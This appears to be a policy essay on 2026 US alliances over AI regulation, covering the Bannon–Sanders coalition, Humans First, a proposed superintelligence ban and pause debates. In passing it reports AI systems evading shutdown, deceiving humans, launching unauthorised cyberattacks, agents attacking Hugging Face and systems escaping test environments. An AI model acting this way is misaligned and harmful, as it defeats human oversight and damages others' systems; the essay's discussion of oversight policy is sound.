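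The institute paid for a poll to show that the public agreed. According to its press release, 83 per cent of respondents agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The results on the Declaration's website, from a survey of 1,004 likely voters, show that 69 per cent want to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. Javorsky told Nguyen that this confirmed what the guests in New Orleans had concluded.

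The poll confirms that the principles are popular, but it did not measure how people feel about the leaders working together. All of Bannon's listeners could want humans to stay in control of AI and still resent him for appearing with Sanders. A more useful question for the leaders would have been whether people would think less of a politician they liked for working with one they disliked.

### Two speeches, one after the other

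The leaders were ready to appear in public together by 15 September, when nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute also organised. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists Blackburn, the Democratic representative Greg Casar and Weingarten among the speakers, along with the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, Salvatore Cordileone, and the evangelical leader Walter Kim. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears, also spoke.

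Bannon spoke directly after Sanders, an arrangement that let them share an audience without agreeing on a text or answering each other. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", according to the public broadcaster NPR, but Bannon did not have to defend the president or sign a joint statement criticising him. Bannon said "We're not doomers" and demanded that Chinese nationals leave American laboratories, minutes after Sanders had asked for a treaty with China. Either man's remarks would have prevented a joint statement. By speaking separately, each reassured his own followers that he had not softened his position.

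Sanders and Bannon did have a common enemy in the AI industry. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, notes that Bannon echoed Sanders's attack on the industry's power when he said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren, the progressive senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Her support is weak evidence that sharing a stage wins over people from the other side. The Assembly may have encouraged her, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for a slowdown that weekend, and a progressive does not take the risk that a Republican would by agreeing with Sanders.

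The speakers had different hopes for the event. Weingarten told Curi that she wanted Democratic politicians to make safety as important as innovation, and she thought it would help them in the midterms. That is a reasonable aim for a union leader who supports Democrats, but Republicans on the same programme were unlikely to share it. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after he had talked to a chatbot, wants Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, but she would not accept it in exchange for a bad AI law. "We don't trade lives," she said. Coalitions usually hold together through such trades, in which one partner accepts a disappointing clause to get another that it badly wants, but some people in this coalition consider them immoral.

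### Humans First, together and apart

Humans First, which started in February 2026, tried to go much further than occasional meetings by bringing staff from the left and right into a single organisation. Allen left *War Room* to help found it. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped to organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, recruited conservatives, and a colleague recruited on the left. The group held nine town-hall meetings in less than a month. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that close to 75 people with a wide range of politics attended one of them, in a New York church.

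Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen around this time that he foresaw no political opposition to the Declaration from either left or right. Critics mostly objected to the people its supporters were associating with, and few attacked its principles.

A reporter for the newsletter Spitfire News went to the New York meeting and liked the people she met, most of whom seemed to be liberals. But she objected that Democrats would supply votes for bipartisan laws and then have little say in how officials used them, because Trump was in office in Washington and Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis were in the states. Nearly everyone at the meeting raised a hand when the organisers asked who was worried about mass surveillance. Yet Humans First supported a bill from DeSantis that would stop children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's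 permission. To comply, companies would probably have to check everyone's age, and might collect identity documents to do it.

This is a serious objection to any alliance with Trump's supporters, and the Democrats' victory in November only partly resolves it. Democrats can now write the bills, but Trump's officials will enforce them until January 2029. A progressive leader could respond by asking for courts or independent agencies to supervise enforcement, but Humans First had no such answer ready.

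The joint organisation lasted less than two months before relaunching in April as a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that "in theory, it was a great idea", but that the left and the right use different words and work in completely different ways. According to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the group, the announcement said that the progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization". The Examiner also suggests a tactical motive, since Republicans controlled Washington and were more likely to listen to other conservatives.

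Kremer could now vouch for AI regulation among Trump's supporters, but vouching works only if followers believe the person doing it is independent. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a plainly partisan article, cites incorporation records that name staff of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as the first employees of Humans First. The center had also lent the group start-up money, and had itself received funds from an organisation financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives heavily to Democrats. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, argued that Humans First was somebody else's project presented as conservative.

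Kremer replied that Humans First had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz, whom she said she did not know. The loan and employment records show where the organisation came from, but not that anyone paid Kremer or her supporters for their opinions. Allen had attacked the AI industry for years before the group existed. Still, Trump supporters who believed the charge, fair or not, would discount anything Kremer told them.

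Organizing separately did bring results. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. This falls short of a pause, but it is more specific than almost anything in the Declaration, and they were asking a president from their own side who did not want to hear it. The signatories could agree on the request partly because they didn't need progressives to approve the wording.

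Keeping the national organisations apart was evidently not enough to end the accusations, because local people who wanted to stop a data centre took whatever help they could get. Humans First called nationwide protests against data centres for 18 July, and some of the local organisers turned out to be Green Party members and activists aligned with the Democrats. Fox News attacked the group over this in *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026).

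The two sides have also moved further apart on policy. In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). A progressive on the staff would almost certainly have opposed the visa restrictions. With no progressives left, the group could adopt demands that please its followers but make a later agreement with the left harder.

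A joint organisation lets each side see what the other is doing and object early, but its leaders have to defend everything it publishes and everyone it employs. Parallel campaigns let leaders speak to their followers in familiar language, but the campaigns' demands may stop matching. The failure of one joint organisation within two months does not prove that such organisations never work. The AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation have both stayed bipartisan, but they mainly lobby and advise legislators and do not have to keep a crowd of activists loyal. For leaders who depend on large followings, parallel campaigns look safer, provided somebody keeps the demands compatible.

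### Dependence on one convener

The Future of Life Institute currently acts as a bridging organisation, a body that several opposed groups trust to convene them and draft common texts. It employs people to work with churches and unions. It has also helped pay for separate events, including a Catholic gathering in Steubenville, Ohio, which the Institute for Family Studies' *The Anti-Chatbot Alliance* (2026) announced for October. In March it was running an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million.

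Groups that would never have contacted one another can meet because the institute invites them and covers the costs. But they may have few ties of their own if the institute loses its funding or changes its priorities. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House, who already call the institute's work "doomerism", can also use its reputation against all of its guests. Some of the press coverage is connected to the institute too. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher. Transformer also ran Woolf's account of the fight over state laws. The disclosure is no reason to reject that account, but there is less independent reporting on the alliance than the number of articles suggests.

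The convener also has its own priorities. The Declaration's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence repeats the institute's 2025 statement almost word for word, so the guests approved something their host had already been campaigning for. Allen warned the New Orleans meeting that no one can "engineer a pro-human movement" and that money and media would not create one. He thought a document could only inspire it.

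The institute cannot protect politicians who take its side, because it is a charity and American law forbids charities to support candidates. A Republican who voted to override Trump's veto would need help in the next primary from people with followers or money. Bannon could praise such a legislator on his programme, but he cannot make his audience vote as he asks. Weingarten leads a large union, but its members also decide for themselves how to vote.

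Her argument for the alliance depends on legislators believing that those members would follow. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on Congress, but that lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some people from the other side joined in. She can also get some of what her members want without Congress or Bannon. When she spoke to Curi before the Assembly, she pointed to an agreement the teachers' unions had negotiated with Microsoft, which promised to keep students' data out of AI training and to tell educators more about how the technology works.

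## Where do the allies disagree once principles become legislation?

Eight days after they both spoke at the Washington assembly, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill that would put the demand for a ban on superintelligence into law, creating offences, prison terms and official posts. Sanders introduced the Senate version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills went to committee and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

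The bill's named backers in Congress are Sanders and three House Democrats: Casar, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* also quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. None of these endorsements would help a Republican justify a vote for it to constituents.

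### What the Act would do

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their summary dated 3 September included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that this covered models already on sale. By 23 September, according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, this part of the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The new wording is easier to defend as a ban on something that does not yet exist.

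Another clause, more likely to catch current models, covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown commands and launching unauthorised cyberattacks. Frontier models have already carried out such attacks. Casar told reporters that the critical target was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

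This clause should appeal to people on the left who regard talk of extinction as marketing, because a tester can check whether a model evades a shutdown command without deciding whether it could end humanity. But the phrase "deceive humans" is broad enough to cover a model that bluffs at poker. Accounts also differ on how strict the clause is. Casar described it as a ban, whereas Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch.

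The pause would begin immediately for systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the new department could adjust every year. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any they had not yet released. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a finished model.) This goes further than halting the development of more capable models, because it also prevents changes to models people already use. Unless the law made an exception for repairs, a company could not retrain a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself. Parents who have joined the campaign to get such products fixed would have reason to object.

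The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The president nominates cabinet secretaries and the Senate confirms them, so the length of the pause could depend on a confirmation fight. Trump could nominate somebody who would write weak rules quickly, and the Democratic Senate could reject the nominee, prolonging the pause. Staffing would also take time. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it took over existing agencies and their employees, whereas an AI department would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulated.

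After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. The secretary would have complete access to the company's digital and physical infrastructure, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

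The 20-year prison sentences would apply to company decision-makers and people outside companies who recklessly broke certain provisions. In law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its charter and assets, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The Act would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies, and export controls. The domestic pause would not depend on any of these. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Many conservatives who dislike the AI companies would raise the same objection.

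### Bannon's alternative and the China question

In September Bannon asked for executive action from Trump rather than an act of Congress. That would be quicker and would not require his followers to support a bill by Bernie Sanders. But after Bannon and other loyalists asked Trump in May to require approval of the most powerful new models, he signed an order in June that created only a voluntary process for sharing models with the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump is unlikely to order a halt if he would not even require approval.

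Sanders wants a treaty with China and cites Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative" who negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons. Reagan's example shows that a conservative president can win his own side's support for such a deal, though missiles are easier for inspectors to count than training runs are to find. Bannon wants to cut China off instead, starting with the Chinese nationals in American laboratories, and Humans First would add export controls.

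Not all conservatives agree with Bannon about China. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI is closer to Sanders on the issue. In early September he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, but he declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill and asked for "a more measured approach". Roll Call reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be a smaller step than a ban.

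Cutting China off cannot produce an international halt, because it gives China no obligation to stop and no reason to admit inspectors. At best it slows Chinese companies down. The effect on how long the United States could halt alone is roughly

**time before China catches up = American lead ÷ the fraction of its speed that China keeps**

Suppose Chinese laboratories need six months at their present pace to reach today's American frontier. If export controls halve that pace, they need twelve months. If controls cut it to a quarter, they need two years. These numbers are invented, and they leave out two factors: smuggled chips, which would shorten the delay, and the loss of new American models to study during a halt, which would lengthen it. But the example shows that Bannon's approach could support a pause of a year or two. Export controls could protect a permanent ban only if they stopped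 Chinese progress altogether, which seems out of reach because China makes its own chips. A permanent ban therefore needs either a treaty or Americans willing to let China overtake them.

Sanders and Bannon could both support restrictions on chip exports. Sanders's bill would stop exports of AI computing hardware to every country without laws comparable to those he wants for America, which would probably include Britain and Japan as well as China. He would lift the restriction once a country passed such laws, so he is using access to chips as leverage. Bannon wants to keep China behind, so he would have little reason to lift it however China behaved. The two could support the same export ban, then disagree over whether to lift it as soon as China offered to negotiate.

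Congress has paid more attention to chips since the election. In early December lawmakers held two hearings, one of them private, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over fears that more powerful chips could have reached Beijing. According to the Associated Press, Elizabeth Warren argued afterwards that his conduct showed why technology billionaires could not police themselves. That argument should appeal to Bannon's audience as well as hers.

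### Who enforces the rules, and what happens to state law?

Conservatives who distrust Washington may not want another cabinet department, and the administration has argued against one in international talks. In September, all 20 members of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed principles that advise governments to use existing regulators for AI, according to Forkast. Two American officials hosted those talks.

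A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, avoids the problem by using the Department of Energy, which already runs the national nuclear laboratories. Hawley introduced it in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The department would have 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme, and a developer who refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill applies above 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders and Casar threshold. It would block the release of untested models but would still let developers train them.

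A milder draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would put frontier AI under the Commerce Department. It would write the department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and provide for independent organisations to verify developers' work. The offices of Rep. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have both published its summary. Liberals would probably be content with either department, but campaigners for a halt would not, because both bills assume that development continues.

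State law divides the allies less. Progressives and populists defended it together in 2025, and they gained another reason to that December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order is awkward for Bannon, who defends the states but asks for executive action from the president who is suing them. Democratic governors also have their own laws to protect. In September Gavin Newsom of California ordered his officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

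Preemption is also the concession the industry would most like in exchange for accepting federal rules. Republican leaders might offer a testing law that overrode state AI laws, and liberals who care most about frontier safety could be tempted to accept it. Greene's wing would see the offer as the proposal it defeated in 2025 with testing requirements added.

### Data centres and jobs

The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 is easier to explain to voters than a computing threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 4214, on 25 March, and it went to committee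 the same day. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* shows no action since then.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that opposition to data centres is one of the few causes Sanders and Bannon openly share. The conditions for ending the freeze are harder to agree on. Besides the conditions on jobs, wealth and union labour that offend libertarians, Congress would have to ensure that new centres did not raise household electricity bills or worsen climate change, that they received no subsidies, and that local people could reject them. A populist could defend most of that list in Texas or Tennessee, but he would find the climate condition much harder to defend, and a single unwelcome condition is enough to lose his vote.

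Voters may not have wanted anything so broad. Landes counts about 33 successful restrictions among some 45 local measures in November, while The Standard's count is 46 out of 47. A law requiring the companies to pay for their own power would address much of the complaint about electricity bills, and the data centres would then be built.

The freeze also divides workers. Electricians and pipefitters would lose construction jobs while it lasted and would gain better terms only on sites built afterwards. The Data Center Coalition, the trade group for data-centre companies, already argues that jobs would be lost, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

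Unions get little from the superintelligence bill. The sponsors' summary mentions neither collective bargaining nor retraining. Sanders has put his economic demands elsewhere, including in a June bill that would create a public wealth fund and tax the stock of the largest AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes that bill as giving the public half ownership of American AI companies and every American a $1,000 dividend. Keeping those demands out of the superintelligence bill makes it easier for conservatives to support, but gives the AFL-CIO less reason to spend effort on it.

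### Child safety, speech and Blackburn's framework

The allies disagree even about protecting children, as the fight over the Kids Online Safety Act shows. The bill, which Blackburn wrote with Blumenthal, would give online platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. Companies tend to remove anything that might get them sued, so if officials treated information about being gay or transgender as harmful, a company might block it for every teenager, and a chatbot might refuse to discuss it.

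Blackburn encouraged this fear in a 2023 interview with a conservative group, when she named protecting children from transgender influence as a priority and then turned to the bill. Her staff denied that it would target any group. Several large LGBTQ organisations dropped their opposition in 2024 after the sponsors narrowed the duty and removed state attorneys general's power to enforce it. The American Civil Liberties Union, which sent people to the New Orleans meeting, still opposed the bill.

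The Senate passed that version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who voted against it, feared that a future Trump administration could use the law to press companies to censor gay, transgender and reproductive-health information. The revised bill gave enforcement of the duty to the Federal Trade Commission. Trump has since chosen the commission's chairman, so the change that reassured people in 2024 is less reassuring now.

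Blackburn's framework for AI, published in December 2025, combines this bill with several others. She presented it as protection for children, creators, conservatives and communities. She helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025, but her framework would override some of those laws, including rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That provision alone would probably lose her the support of the progressives who voted with her against the ban.

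The proposal would also do little to slow frontier AI. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, it provides for voluntary agreements with developers, standard safety tests for frontier models, and annual recommendations to Congress. It would also fund a national research resource that gives students, universities and small businesses access to computing power and large datasets. Populists who want to weaken the largest companies may like that, but it would put public money into AI development, which other campaigners want to reduce.

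### Plans since the election

The morning after the midterms, Ansari called for a pause "on day 1" of the new Congress. She is finishing her first term and does not lead a committee. More senior Democrats have been less specific. Ted Lieu, one of the party's House leaders, criticised Republicans for letting the industry "run wild", but his own bill provides for emergency shutdowns. Wilkins reports that the measures Democrats are preparing deal with data centres' electricity use and companies' liability for their products, and that it is unclear whether the party's moderates would support the superintelligence ban.

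Liability is more likely than most of these ideas to hold the allies together. Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a bill in 2025 to let people sue over harmful AI products, and Robin Hanson has made the libertarian case for something similar. Some members of both parties also want faster oversight. In September, ten of them in the House urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills after several systems had escaped their test environments.

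### The package that survives

The table records what people in each group have said, signed or voted for. "Tolerates" means they have accepted or asked for something close to the clause. The people named cannot speak for their whole group, and most of the libertarian evidence comes from opponents of a halt. The table omits Steinhauser's refusal to endorse the superintelligence bill because he did not say which clause he disliked.

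| Clause | Religious groups | Populist conservatives | Left | Liberals | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Supports: Moore, Kim | Supports: Bannon | Supports: Sanders and Casar | Supports: Rice | Refuses: Ball |
| Immediate pause above 10^25 operations | Unknown | Unknown | Supports: Sanders, Ansari | Unknown | Refuses: Londoño |
| New department that licenses developers | Unknown | Unknown | Supports: Sanders, Casar | Unknown | Refuses: Cato |
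| Compulsory federal tests or approval before release | Unknown | Supports: Bannon, Hawley | Supports: Sanders, in the U.S. Senate text | Supports: Blumenthal | Refuses: Cato |
| Treaty with China | Tolerates: Pope Leo | Refuses: Bannon | Supports: Sanders | Unknown | Unknown |
| Controls on chip exports to China | Unknown | Supports: Humans First | Supports: Sanders | Supports: the Biden administration | Unknown |
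| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Refuses: religious conservatives in 2025 | Refuses: Greene, Bannon | Refuses: Sanders | Refuses: Cantwell | Refuses: Paul |
| Data-centre freeze tied to labour and climate laws | Unknown | Unknown | Supports: Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Unknown | Refuses: Thierer |
| A say for unions in how employers use AI | Tolerates: Pope Leo | Tolerates: Toscano | Supports: AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Unknown | Unknown |
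| Duty of care towards children online | Unknown | Supports: Blackburn | Refuses: American Civil Liberties Union | Supports: Blumenthal | Refuses: Paul, in 2024 |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Unknown | Supports: Hawley | Unknown | Supports: Durbin | Supports: Hanson |

Nineteen of the 55 cells are unknown, and seven of those belong to religious groups. Churches have said much about human dignity but almost nothing about computing thresholds, so campaigners may gain more by asking them about particular clauses than by collecting more signatures on general principles.

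If any group's refusal removes a clause, three remain: chip controls, a say for unions, and liability. State laws would also stay in force, since all five groups refuse preemption. Some of the three clauses may remain only because nobody has asked the libertarians about them. The package would not halt anything, because American companies could keep training larger models as long as they paid for the damage.

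Without the libertarians, the remaining allies agree on a good deal more. Bannon and Sanders both support a ban on superintelligence and compulsory testing before release. But such testing does not stop training, and without a pause or a licensing system, the ban would take effect only when somebody could show that a particular system met the definition of superintelligence, by which time a company would already have built it.

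No populist conservative in the table has accepted or refused the pause, the clause that would stop frontier training. Campaigners could offer them a version that has a fixed end date, is enforced by the Department of Energy, tightly controls chips for China and leaves state laws alone. It would need an exception letting companies repair existing products, and the treaty, the climate conditions and the duty of care would have to go into separate bills. This law would halt frontier development in the United States for perhaps a year or two. Sanders would then have to persuade his allies to negotiate with China before the time ran out, and Bannon would still oppose it.

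## Does a wider alliance weaken the demand, and should AI companies belong to it?

A one- or two-year American pause with no treaty would disappoint many of the people who have campaigned longest for a halt, who mostly fear that humans will lose control of AI. Some think compromises like this are the only way for a small movement to win anything, while others think each new ally makes the final law less likely to stop frontier training. They also disagree about whether the alliance should include AI companies, whose chief executives began asking for slower AI development in September 2026.

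### Anyone who wants a pause, for any reason

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, describes it as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training for whatever reason. She mainly fears extinction, but also worries about AI systems that might turn out to be conscious. Its members include artists who object to the use of their work, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, climate activists, and campaigners against deepfakes. She thinks a pause suits all of them because, whatever the danger, stopping is the sensible response to a powerful technology that nobody understands.

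A pause would help some members of the alliance more than others. More capable models could replace more workers, so stopping training would help people who fear for their jobs as well as people who fear extinction. It would do less for people worried about deepfakes, which can already be made with existing software that a pause wouldn't affect. Critics of PauseAI add that a ban on image generators would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

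Other supporters of a broad alliance blame the handful of companies that decide what to build and release, whether the result is a chatbot that treats people unfairly or the forerunner of a superintelligence. People who consider today's AI stupid and people who consider it nearly superhuman can therefore both want to curb these companies and slow their research. But they may want different remedies. For example, if the government took over the laboratories, the companies would lose their power but training could continue.

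Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a more practical case for a wider alliance. At most a couple of hundred people came to a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, some with slogans that only insiders would understand. The article also cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy, who then led left-wing organising at Humans First, told Transformer that the cause would never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power". The Future of Life Institute helps to fund Transformer's publisher, but the point about numbers is hard to dispute, since few Republicans would defy Trump for the sake of two hundred protesters in San Francisco.

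The same poll should worry the founders of a broad movement, because if most people rank extinction last, most new members probably will too, and they could soon outnumber the founders. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about their other complaints about AI. The group still puts extinction first when it talks to politicians, and steers questions about data centres back to it. A single organisation can do this because its leaders control the message, but in a coalition, the Future of Life Institute can't tell a teachers' union what to say to Congress.

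### The case for a narrower movement

In *Press Play To Continue*, written in spring 2026 after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data-centre bill, Leicht argues that people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose the campaign for a pause. Groups that worry about jobs, wealth or the environment have more voters and bigger lobbies than those worried about catastrophe, so he says they will win when the groups bargain over conflicting details. The result might be a pause without export controls, or limits on releasing models but none on developing them. Politicians also want something to show before the next presidential primaries, and a treaty takes years, so he expects them to pass the American part and promise the rest for later.

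Leicht thinks this would be worse than passing nothing, because if the United States stopped alone, computing power, investment and researchers would move abroad, and progress would resume where democracies could not control it. He likes much about the present situation, in which a shortage of chips prevents sudden jumps, several private companies compete, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He would begin with transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, then build up independent assessors and use their findings to write narrow laws.

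His optimism is now less justified than his account of bargaining. He wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and he expected his plan to take "months to years". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. If so, assessors may not have enough time to report before Congress acts.

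The Sanders and Casar bill partly confirms Leicht's fears, because it would start a pause in America without waiting for a treaty. But it includes the export controls he thought might get lost, and it leaves out the sponsors' economic demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who fear extinction, had already met Sanders at their institute in February. Whether the bill keeps its current form will become clearer when the sponsors need votes from members with other priorities.

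Some campaigners also object that a broad alliance may win supporters who don't understand the danger. The measures most likely to prevent a loss of control are drastic, such as limits on how many advanced chips a private person may own. These campaigners think legislators will accept such measures only if they understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control it. They would rather spend a meeting with a legislator explaining that than discussing electricity bills. They also warn of a "conflationary alliance", whose members use one term for different things. For example, some members may use "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction, while others mean stopping chatbots from giving offensive answers.

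Support from legislators who don't understand a halt well is more useful for passing it than for keeping it in force. A representative could vote for a register of chips because a union in her district asked her to, but she would have little reason to defend the register when a local computer company complained about the paperwork.

The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor criticises the earlier, narrow strategy, in which a small group tried to persuade influential people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful. He argues that this inspired entrepreneurs to found OpenAI and other leading laboratories. He expects the same message to make the American government develop AI for military use instead of stopping it. He also complains that most people who want to slow AI development never explain how going slower would lead to more care.

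His first charge has some support. According to Transformer, too, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped to motivate OpenAI's founding. Trump's attitude fits the second, because he accepts that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous. The third is less convincing than it was. Amodei explains that researchers could not learn much about deception or cheating from the models of 2023 because they were too weak, whereas current models are a "gold mine". He thinks even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

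A broad alliance may avoid part of the problem Landau-Taylor describes, because parents who complain that a chatbot harmed their child give generals no reason to want a more powerful chatbot.

### What would show dilution?

A broad movement will always spend some of its time on other harms, so one speech about electricity bills is little evidence that the demand for a pause has been diluted. Dilution matters if the alliance leaves people who fear a loss of control over AI with a worse chance of a real halt than they would have had alone.

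Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow campaign has a 1 per cent chance of winning a pause that stops frontier training. A broad campaign has a 10 per cent chance of passing some law, and *q* is the chance that a law it passes would really stop training. If any other law would be merely useless, the broad campaign is better when

**0.10*q* > 0.01, which means *q* > 10%**

Leicht thinks a weak law would do harm. If it did half as much harm as a real pause would do good, the condition becomes

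**0.10[*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*)] > 0.01, which means *q* > 40%**

But if a weak law were a useful first step, worth more than a tenth of a real pause, the broad campaign would be better even if *q* were zero. Two campaigners could therefore agree on how much their allies would weaken a bill and still disagree about whether to have allies, because they disagree about what a weak law would achieve.

Nobody can measure *q* in advance, but campaigners can look for signs of it. If other grievances were displacing the central one, the ban on superintelligence would disappear from texts that allies write together, but it has not. The Pro-Human AI Declaration keeps the 2025 statement's ban, although it is now one principle among 33. Allies are more likely to drop the ban when they write alone. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute left it out of its own statement, and since Humans First became a conservative group,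 its main demands would let American companies keep training larger models.

The claim that companies or politicians could get allies to drop the demand by offering concessions is harder to judge, because Congress hasn't yet offered any. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats plan to introduce their bills on electricity use and liability. If such a bill passed and the unions and consumer groups that signed the Declaration then stopped asking for a ban, that would be good evidence for the critics' claim. If they kept asking, it would suggest that smaller victories can hold a movement together.

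Pollsters could test how well supporters of a halt understand the reasons for it by asking whether they would still want one if AI companies paid for their own electricity and compensated everyone who lost a job. Those who said no would be useful allies until the companies agreed to pay.

### The companies' own call to slow down

In July 2026, before their bosses spoke up, senior staff from several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ* attributes the statement to the laboratories themselves. Shorouk News is more specific about who signed and is probably right. The difference matters because employees can't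 commit their companies to anything.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he is asking for less than a pause.

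Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea. Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Altman replied on 13 September that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start.

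Six days after the essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming the companies had made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Finance.ua, the customers accept that safety may require a pause but don't think companies should arrange one privately. The suit may fail, because executives can publicly agree with an essay without making a deal. Still, it gives the companies a selfish reason to prefer a law to a private agreement, since obeying Congress is legally much safer than cooperating with a competitor.

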